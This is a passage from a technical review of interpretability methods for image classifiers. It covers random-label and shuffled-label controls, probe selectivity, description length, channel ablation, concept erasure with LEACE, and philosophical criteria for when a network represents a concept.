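√((vᵀWv)(vᵀW⁻¹v)) − 1,

then add up the results over all components. If v is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, the two factors are λ and 1/λ, and the term is zero. Otherwise it is positive. In two dimensions, if W has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and its eigenvectors are at 45 degrees to the components, the total is 0.5. With eigenvalues of 1.1 and 1, the same rotation gives only 0.002. This is deliberate, because nobody can measure the direction of an eigenvector precisely when another eigenvalue is almost equal.

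A weakness of the measure is that untrained filters vary about equally in all directions, so their misalignment with any set of directions is near zero. Maennel and colleagues therefore also calculated the misalignment with a random set of perpendicular directions as a baseline. In a network with 256 filters, the misalignment with the principal components stayed very small compared with this baseline throughout training, with both random and real labels.

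### The split-half check

Before comparing eigenvectors, Maennel and colleagues checked how precisely they could measure them. They computed the covariance of 5 by 5 patches from the first 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and again from the other 30,000. The inner products between matching eigenvectors were all above 0.975, so the squared overlaps were above 0.95. Because this calculation used no labels, an overlap that high between two large samples of photographs is not evidence of a concept. The check used only one sample size, so it does not show how quickly the agreement arises as the sample grows.

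The filters were harder to measure. Between two groups of 30 networks trained on random labels, the inner products for the twelve leading eigenvectors ranged from 0.598 to 0.974. Each group supplied only 1,920 filters, compared with millions of patches. The fifth and sixth eigenvalues were also nearly equal (0.107 and 0.104), and their eigenvectors had partly mixed. The fifth eigenvector had a squared overlap of 0.74 with the other group's fifth eigenvector, but 0.87 of its squared length lay in the plane spanned by that group's fifth and sixth. Because eigenvectors can mix in this way, comparing subspaces is safer than comparing single eigenvectors.

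A direction that improves accuracy on the real task need not have come from the labels, since directions derived from image statistics can also help. Maennel and colleagues built the starting filters of a network with three convolutional layers from the principal components of each layer's input, without using labels. After 100 steps of training on real labels, the network reached 40 per cent test accuracy, compared with 31 per cent for one that started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56 and 53 per cent.

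### Filter shapes and channel mixtures

Deeper layers show a similar division between what comes from image statistics and what comes from the task. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) separated how a convolutional filter combines neighbouring positions from how it mixes channels. For the spatial part, they computed the covariance of the filter weights over positions, averaged over all channels. From the second layer onwards, the leading eigenvectors formed nearly the same set of patterns at every depth, for filters of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet with random labels had the same patterns, slightly distorted.

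The channel mixtures did depend on the labels. The channels of separately trained networks don't correspond, so Guth and Ménard first found the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto another's. They then compared the covariances of the channel weights on a scale where 0 is the similarity to a random rotation and 1 is about the most that the limited number of neurons allows. Two networks trained on real labels from different starting weights were very similar. A network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels scored only about 0.2.

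However, networks trained on two different sets of random labels had similar channel mixtures up to the fifth layer. Separately trained networks can therefore learn similar directions well beyond the first layer, even when there is no class to learn. Data augmentation may explain part of the similarity. Guth and Ménard gave flipped and shifted copies of a photograph the same random label, which encourages the network to ignore such changes. Maennel and colleagues avoided augmentation because they regard it as a weak form of supervision.

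Edge-like filter shapes and first-layer principal components thus reflect the statistics of photographs and would appear at about the same sample sizes whatever the labels were. The task is more likely to affect how later layers mix channels.

### A shuffled-label test for the label-weighted covariance

The same kind of control would suit the overlap experiment on CIFAR-10, though this is a proposal, not a reported result. One would shuffle the labels among the images within each sample and then recompute the eigenvectors. Shuffling leaves the photographs and the numbers of animal and vehicle labels unchanged.

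The overlap under shuffling can be well above the chance level. In the earlier example, a layer has one direction of variance 10, such as brightness, and 99 of variance 1. If the labels are shuffled separately in two disjoint samples, a rough calculation from random matrix theory gives a squared overlap of about 0.3 between the two leading eigenvectors, compared with 0.01 expected for random vectors. The noise in the label-weighted covariance is largest in the entries that involve brightness, so the leading eigenvector leans towards brightness in both samples.

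This overlap hardly changes with n once there are many more images than channels, because additional images shrink all the noise by the same factor and leave the eigenvectors as unstable as before. If a direction truly correlates with the label, its overlap rises towards 1 as n grows. A flat curve for shuffled labels and a rising one for real labels would therefore be good evidence that the labels matter.

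A second version would keep the original design, in which every subset lies inside the reference set, but shuffle the labels once across the whole reference set. Each image would then have the same shuffled label in every subset. The resulting curve would show how much of the original rise came from shared images. For layer 2, it would also be useful to find the layer-1 directions with real labels and shuffle only afterwards. Otherwise layer 2 would receive a worse input as well as meaningless labels.

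Shuffling cannot exclude brightness altogether. If vehicles really are photographed in brighter light, brightness has a true label correlation and passes the test.

### What random weights already provide

Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can read from features that were not learned. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compared networks with fixed random filters to networks with trained filters on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

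| Convolutional layers | Random filters | Learned filters | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% | 8.7 points |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% | 14.5 points |

With one layer, learning the filters hardly helps. The gain from learning grows with depth, mainly because a third trained layer adds six points and a third random layer adds almost nothing. These results compare separate networks, each with its best filter size and width, rather than layers of one network. Still, they suggest that a probe accuracy of 66 per cent at a first layer would not be evidence of learning.

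Gilbert and colleagues trained a scale and an offset before each activation function, so their random networks were not completely untrained. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports lower accuracies for random networks in which only the final layer was trained, and suggests that such extra parameters explain the difference. A control network for probing should have no trained parameters outside the probe.

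Freezing only part of each filter reduces accuracy even less. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) reports results for standard architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with their spatial filters frozen at random values and all other parameters learned. Except for ResNet-18, these networks were 3.2 to 8.2 percentage points less accurate than normally trained ones. The gap was smaller in architectures where a trained 1 by 1 convolution can recombine the random filters' outputs, which fits Guth and Ménard's finding that the task mostly affects how channels are mixed.

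Random weights are also a weaker baseline than filters copied from image patches. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021), earlier single-layer networks that used random image patches as filters reached about 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and about 85 per cent with hundreds of thousands of patches. Patch filters contain image statistics but no label information, so they separate the effects of image statistics and labels better than random weights do.

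### Training can make a feature less readable

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied individual properties instead of overall accuracy. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and fitted linear probes to the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 before and after training.

In an untrained AlexNet, probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. On a second dataset, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter, probes on the same layer identified both letters with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent by chance.

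Training a network on one property made that property more readable, unless it was already at the maximum, and made the others less readable, though still above chance. A layer can therefore score lower after training than it did in the untrained network, so a low score after training does not show that the layer never contained the property.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data in which two properties predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained network. The less favoured property sometimes became less readable than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. A network that separates animals from vehicles by background colour might likewise suppress shape. Easily extracted features were also more consistent between training runs than difficult ones, so a reproducibility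 test will tend to find the easy ones first.

### Making the untrained baseline fair

An untrained network's score depends on how one fits the probe. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed a vision transformer for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The trained network reached an R² (the share of variance in the positions that the probe predicts) of 0.88, and an untrained copy reached 0.33. But the probe used a fixed ridge penalty, which affects low-variance features more strongly, and the untrained features had lower variance. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the untrained copy reached 0.66. Comparisons across sample sizes should therefore use a penalty tuned separately for each network and layer.

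They argue from theory that a linear probe can decode almost any smooth property from a sufficiently wide layer of random features, so probe accuracy alone cannot show that a property is prominent in a layer. They suggest also predicting the activations from the property. In the same network, the positions accounted for 2 per cent of the variance in the activations before training and 18 per cent after. The reverse measure also has limits. On two standard benchmarks of generated images, the properties were easier to decode from the trained network than from the untrained one, but accounted for a smaller share of the variance in its activations. The measure also gives a low score to a feature with little variance, even if the network relies on that feature.

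Training improves probe results more for some architectures than for others, so each architecture needs its own untrained control. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), a study of data from nuclear physics detectors, probes on untrained encoders already did much better than a naive classifier, and training helped a ResNet more than a PointNet.

### Control tasks and selectivity

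A control task tests what the probe can learn by itself, whereas an untrained network tests what the layer contributes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its category.

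Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn arbitrary categories almost as well.

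Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers:

| Representation | Accuracy, linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has the higher accuracy, but it is closer to the input, where words are easier to recognise. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity. Layer 2 is barely more accurate than the untrained layer but much more selective.

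### From words to photographs

Control tasks are still standard practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. But photographs have no direct counterpart to a word that recurs thousands of times. If every photograph has its own random label, a probe can memorise the labels it trains on, but its accuracy on new photographs stays near chance.

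Several recent papers use this simple kind of control. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that probes on a vision-language model's image features scored 10.4 per cent on shuffled object classes and 4.7 per cent on shuffled dog breeds. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer letter to each question about an image. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models of symbol sequences, uses ten shuffles over three trained copies of each model, and its average control accuracy on a task with two answers stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. Such tests can expose an overlap between training and test data, and repeated shuffles show how much scores vary by chance. Otherwise, selectivity measured with these controls is little more than accuracy minus the chance level.

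A closer equivalent would attach the random labels to something that recurs. CIFAR-10's original classes could play the part of words. There are 210 ways to divide ten classes into groups of six and four, and only one of them separates animals from vehicles. One could fit a probe for the real division and for a sample of the others. If a layer gives 95 per cent for animals against vehicles and an average of 75 per cent for arbitrary divisions, its selectivity is 20 points. (These numbers are invented.)

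Brightness and colour recur too, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) contains a design that could deal with them. Its probes predict which internal states of a language model lead to a correct answer when transferred. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so the paper uses two controls for position. One gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other relationship between states and labels.

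For photographs, one could shuffle the labels among images of similar brightness. Suppose 70 per cent of the bright photographs show vehicles and 70 per cent of the dark ones show animals. A probe that uses only brightness then scores 70 per cent on both the real and the shuffled labels. If a layer's probe scores 72 per cent on the real labels, at most two points come from anything other than brightness. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies language models, proposes that a probe should have to beat both random labels and the best classifier that uses only surface differences. On CIFAR-10, that classifier could use average colour, contrast and edge orientation.

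### Replies from those who defend probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads a property from a representation and one that learns the task. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Every probe underestimates this value, so the most accurate probe is the best, however complex it is. As a control, they use a reduced version of the representation, such as the identity of the word alone, instead of random labels. For one grammatical task, the language model BERT contained at most 12 per cent more information than this control.

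Their definition implies, as they point out, that a representation contains no more information about a property than the original sentence does, just as a layer of an image network contains no more than the pixels. If "learned" meant "contains the information", no concept would ever emerge. Probes are useful for studying emergence only if we ask how easily a property can be extracted, so the definition of "learned" must include limits on the probe.

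*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. Its method, which probes a language model through learned prompts, scored 74.5 per cent on random word categories. Other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself, so the representation had apparently helped with the arbitrary task. The same could easily happen with the CIFAR-10 class divisions. A network trained on all ten classes separates each of them in its last layer, so a probe there would do well on any division, and selectivity would be close to zero even though "animal" was perfectly readable.

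### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how much effort the probe needs. The measure is the number of bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both have the layer's activations. In the simplest version, the sender transmits a small first batch of labels without a probe. Both people then fit the same probe to that batch and use its predictions to encode the next, larger batch, and so on. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to send, one at 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one at 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. The total is small if the probe becomes accurate after few examples.

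On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random categories than on the real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent). But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random categories and only 173 for the real ones. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For word categories, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with the first trained layer and 95.7 per cent with a random one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Ranking by accuracy put the real and random categories of the word vectors in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while ranking by description length did so for none.

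Description length suits the question of how easily a property can be extracted from a layer, but it is again confounded by layer width. Of the two frozen layers in the earlier example, the one with 5,000 channels would have a longer description length than the one with 100, even though it is no less trained. A fair comparison on CIFAR-10 would therefore track how far each layer's description length falls below that of its untrained version as the network's training set grows.

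### Which control for which measurement

Some of the controls in this table are established, and others, such as the shuffles for the label-weighted covariance, are proposals. None of them shows whether the network uses a direction, because showing that requires an intervention.

| Measurement | Possible false positive | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector overlap between two samples | A high-variance direction, such as brightness, leads in both | Shuffle the labels separately in disjoint samples |
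| Overlap with a reference set that contains the subset | The two calculations share images | Shuffle the labels once for the whole reference set and repeat |
| Eigenvalue outside the bulk | A high-variance direction correlates with the labels by chance | Compare with the largest eigenvalue over many shuffles |
| Edge-like filters, or filters aligned with principal components | Image statistics alone produce them | Train on random labels |
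| Similar directions in separately trained networks | The networks share an architecture and the same kind of images | Compare networks trained on different random labels |
| Gradient outer product that resembles the filter covariance | Both matrices are close to the identity | Calculate the same correlation before training |
| Layer that settles early in training | The layer starts close to its final state | Measure progress from the untrained layer |
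| High probe accuracy | Random features already make the property readable | Probe an untrained copy, with its own ridge penalty |
| Probe accuracy that rises with the network's training set | The probe also receives more images | Keep the probe's training set fixed |
| Readable class or part | Brightness or colour predicts the label | Shuffle labels among images of similar brightness and colour |
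| Channel that matches a named concept | The best of a thousand matches is good by chance | Compare the channel's maps with regions labelled in other photographs |
| High TCAV score | A random vector can also score 1 | Use vectors that separate one random set of photographs from another |

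## Interventions: does the network use the direction?

An intervention tests whether the network uses a direction by changing a layer's activations and measuring the effect on the output. This is the most direct test, because probes and overlap measurements leave the network unchanged. The results can still mislead, because it is hard to change one feature without changing anything else.

### A direction that the next layer ignores

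In the four-image example, the high-variance direction (0.6, 0.8), which might represent brightness, is reproducible and readable. But the readout's weights, −0.8 and 0.6, are perpendicular to it, so brightness has no effect on the answer. This would be true even if most bright photographs showed vehicles, so that brightness predicted the label.

Removing each direction in turn confirms this. To project a unit vector v out of an activation h, we subtract the part of h that lies along v:

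h′ = h − (v·h)v.

For the dog, v·h is 10 when v is the brightness direction. Subtracting 10 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 11) leaves (−4, 3), and the readout is still 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.

| Image | Original activations | Without brightness | Without the separating direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 11) | (−4, 3) | (6, 8) |
| Frog | (−10, −5) | (−4, 3) | (−6, −8) |
| Ship | (10, 5) | (4, −3) | (6, 8) |
| Truck | (−2, −11) | (4, −3) | (−6, −8) |

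Removing brightness leaves the readout at 5 for the animals and −5 for the vehicles, but removing the separating direction makes it zero for all four.

### Deleting, projecting and adding

Deleting a unit is the special case of projection in which v points along a single channel. In a convolutional network, the researcher sets that channel's whole feature map to zero for every image. For any other direction, the researcher applies the projection formula at each position.

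Both methods set the feature to zero, which is its average only if the activations are centred, and activations after a ReLU are not. We can set the feature to its average instead by subtracting (v·h − v·μ)v from h, where μ is the average activation.

A third method adds a multiple of v. Adding −10 times the separating direction to the dog's activations gives (10, 5), which are exactly the ship's, and the answer changes to "vehicle". Removal tests whether the output depends on a feature, while addition tests whether changing the feature is enough to change the answer. (The TCAV score only predicts the effect of a very small addition.)

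Almost any change to a layer makes a network somewhat worse, so researchers repeat the intervention with random directions as a control. These directions should have about the same variance as the target. A random direction in 5,000 channels has, on average, 1/5,000 of the layer's total variance, so removing it changes very little. Removing a leading eigenvector may change the activations far more and lower accuracy for that reason alone. Random mixtures of the leading principal components can serve as controls with similar variance. If removing the target lowers accuracy by six points and removing a matched random direction lowers it by five, there is little evidence that the network depends on the target in particular.

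### Deleting single channels

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks that generalise well rely less on single directions. They trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and other networks on handwritten digits and ImageNet. They deleted more and more units in random order and recorded accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on partly random labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels.

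Morcos and colleagues found the same relationship without random labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on normal CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. If networks trained on few images also memorise more, removing any direction may reduce their performance more, so an experiment that varies sample size needs separate random controls at each size.

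They also tested whether channels that respond mainly to one class are especially important. Their selectivity index is the difference between a channel's average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all the other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A channel that averages 3 for frogs and 1 for everything else scores 2/4, or 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was −0.428, so deleting more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers.

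In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately and reached a different conclusion. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the channels in that layer, deleting the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

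The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will look substantial partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's coordinates at random and deleting the resulting directions one at a time. The largest drop was smaller than when they deleted real channels. Both figures come from the worst-hit class, so the comparison accounts for that selection, but they did not match the random directions to the channels for variance.

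The two results are compatible. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers average accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective channels lowered overall accuracy less, but lowered accuracy on the most affected class more. On CIFAR-10, a 23-point loss for ships would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easier to notice. It would still be sensible to report the effect of an intervention on the animal-or-vehicle task separately for each of the ten original classes.

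### Training a network to do without selective channels

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that deleting a channel shows what happens when a network loses a channel it had throughout training, but not whether it needed to learn such a channel at all. They therefore added a penalty on the channels' average selectivity index to the training loss, and trained 20 networks at each penalty strength.

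In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect test accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around two percentage points. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

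This is consistent with the bed channel result, because an ordinary network can depend on a selective channel even if another network could learn the same task without one. The less selective networks may still have had directions for the classes. They still classified the images, so the information must have been present in combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had merely moved the selectivity from single channels to such combinations. They searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum had also fallen, though it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

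The importance of single channels also depends on other training choices. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training, withstood the deletion of channels better. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random channels during training, spread class information more evenly over the layer where they applied it but made single channels in the layer below more important. A comparison between layers should therefore keep these settings fixed.

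### Why an effect can be misleading, and so can its absence

Removing a direction can produce activations that no image would produce. In the four-image example, it moves the dog and the ship to (6, 8), where none of the original images lay. Later layers were never trained on such inputs, so a drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the feature. Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their average reduced accuracy more than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. This may be because many channels are often at zero after a ReLU and rarely at their average. Replacing the feature with its value from another photograph keeps that feature within its normal range, though its combination with the other features may still be unusual.

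The opposite error is to conclude that the network doesn't use a direction when other directions are compensating for its removal. Suppose two channels are both +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and the network answers according to the sign of their sum. Deleting either channel leaves every answer correct, but deleting both makes the sum zero for every image, so the network can't tell animals from vehicles. Measuring the output score would reveal the dependence, because deleting one channel halves the sum, from 2 to 1 for an animal. Deleting directions in groups can also reveal it. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the ten channels that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average, while deleting random channels had a negligible effect.

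### When the wrong feature goes with the target

Interventions on named concepts usually start from a probe's direction, which may also include features correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. A probe that maximises the margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, will use a correlated feature if that widens the margin.

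In an invented example, a layer has a shape feature and a background feature, and the network classifies images only by the sign of the shape feature. The background feature is positive for land and negative for water. Three land images have (shape, background) values of (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and three water images have the same values with the signs reversed. The background feature alone separates land from water with a margin of 1, but a probe along the diagonal (1, 1) has a margin of 1.41, so a maximum-margin probe lies along the diagonal.

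| Original land image | After projecting out the probe's direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.79, −0.47) |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (0.53, −0.32) |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.32, 0.79) |

Projecting out the diagonal removes the first image's shape signal and gives the second image's shape signal the wrong sign. The same happens to the corresponding water images. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent to chance, although the network never used the background.

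Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in language models. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to rely on it. They then applied iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. On an artificial dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the chance level. On real text, the method also severely damaged the classifiers when the concept and the task label were correlated. In both cases, it would have been wrong to conclude from the drop that the classifier used the concept. They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, and the same check would work for image networks.

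*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that does not depend on a probe's margin. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. The method makes these averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and then reverses the rescaling. In the table, no shape sign changes, so the network remains 100 per cent accurate. The three land images now average (0, 0), as do the three water images.

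The choice of removal method can change which layer seems to use a concept. *LEACE* compares methods for removing information about a word's part of speech from BERT, a 12-layer language model. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes read part of speech best from earlier layers. Removing a concept may therefore do the most damage at a different layer from the one where the concept is easiest to read.

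Even exact linear erasure of a concept also affects features correlated with it. In the table, LEACE reduces the shape value of the second image from 1 to 0.53 because shape also helps predict the background. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a concept across all the data from erasing it separately within each class of the task, and discusses SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

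Linear erasure also misses features that predict a concept only through their square. Such a feature has the same average in every class, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. Many of the directions in the animal-or-vehicle experiments may be such features, so projecting out the eigenvector itself is the better test for them.

### What counts as representing a concept

Philosophers have proposed more demanding criteria than an effect on the output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three, which she describes as building blocks for a theory and not as necessary and sufficient conditions. They are written for language models, but they also make sense for image networks:

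- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe can establish.
- **Use:** the system uses that information for its task. Reducing the information should make the output worse, while probes for other properties should give nearly the same results as before.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. When they are, correcting them should improve the output.

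The third criterion is needed because information alone does not distinguish a correct state from an error. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a person wearing prisms that shift the visual field reaches left for an object on the right, even though their internal state carries as much information about the object as it would without the prisms. *Representation in large language models* (2025) nevertheless rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes use the main requirement, meaning that later operations must be sensitive to what a state is about, not only to its position in a statistical space.

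An eigenvector from the animal-or-vehicle task meets the information criterion if its correlation with the label holds up on new images. A linear probe may miss this relationship, but Harding allows any probe that can plausibly stand in for the later layers, which can compute something close to a square. The use criterion requires an intervention. There is good evidence that the network uses the eigenvector if projecting it out lowers accuracy more than projecting out matched random directions does, and probes for brightness and edge orientation still give the same results.

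Whether an eigenvector misrepresents an input depends on what the eigenvector represents. Suppose it responds to mottled textures, and a photograph of a rusty ship activates it so strongly that the network classifies the ship as an animal. The eigenvector misrepresents the ship if it represents "animal", but if it represents "mottled", it is accurate and the error lies in how the later layers use it. Resetting the eigenvector's activation to a value typical of vehicles corrects the classification in both cases, so the intervention cannot distinguish between them.

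*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) raises a related problem for Network Dissection, concept vectors and similar methods. It argues that these methods provide evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts, but are unreliable because users specify a concept through examples, which do not fully determine its meaning. Photographs of animals could equally well be examples of "mottled" if most of the animals are mottled. Adding smooth animals and mottled vehicles would help to separate the two concepts, but could not exclude every other reading.

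The eigenvector may not match any human concept. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022) uses the term "non-conceptual content" for internal patterns that people cannot grasp, even if those patterns are useful for prediction. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions whether the usual methods show that networks store human concepts in single units. An eigenvector could therefore be reproducible, carry information about the label and be used by the network without being a concept in the sense used in these philosophy papers.

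### When does a direction come into use?

None of these studies trained the same network on different numbers of images, so they do not show how many images a network needs before it uses a direction. The closest experiment varied training time. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) deleted channels from ResNet-50 at different points in its training on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Deleting the most selective channels did more damage during this early period than later, although deleting random channels did more damage than deleting selective ones throughout. In the last group of layers, selective channels remained important until the end of training.

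Ranadive and colleagues also applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle layers, starting at different epochs. A strong penalty permanently lowered accuracy if it was applied from the start of training and stayed on, but the same penalty had little effect if it started after one epoch or later. The layers thus seem to depend on selective channels briefly at the start of training and much less afterward. If the same happens as sample size grows, a direction could be important at 2,000 images and nearly unused at 50,000, and testing only the fully trained network would miss its earlier importance.

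*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* fits a probe for each chess concept at every depth of the network and at many points in training, which shows where and when the concept becomes readable. The same design, with sample sizes in place of training steps and an intervention added to each probe, could show whether directions become readable before the network uses them.

Accuracy would be a poor measure of whether the network uses the direction at small sample sizes. Always answering "animal" on the animal-or-vehicle task is right 60 per cent of the time, so a network with 70 per cent accuracy can lose only ten points before it falls to that baseline, while one with 95 per cent can lose 35. The same direction could therefore appear to become more important as n grows because there is more accuracy to lose. It would be better to measure how far the intervention moves the output score,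 relative to the normal spread of scores in that network, and to compare this with the effect of matched random directions.
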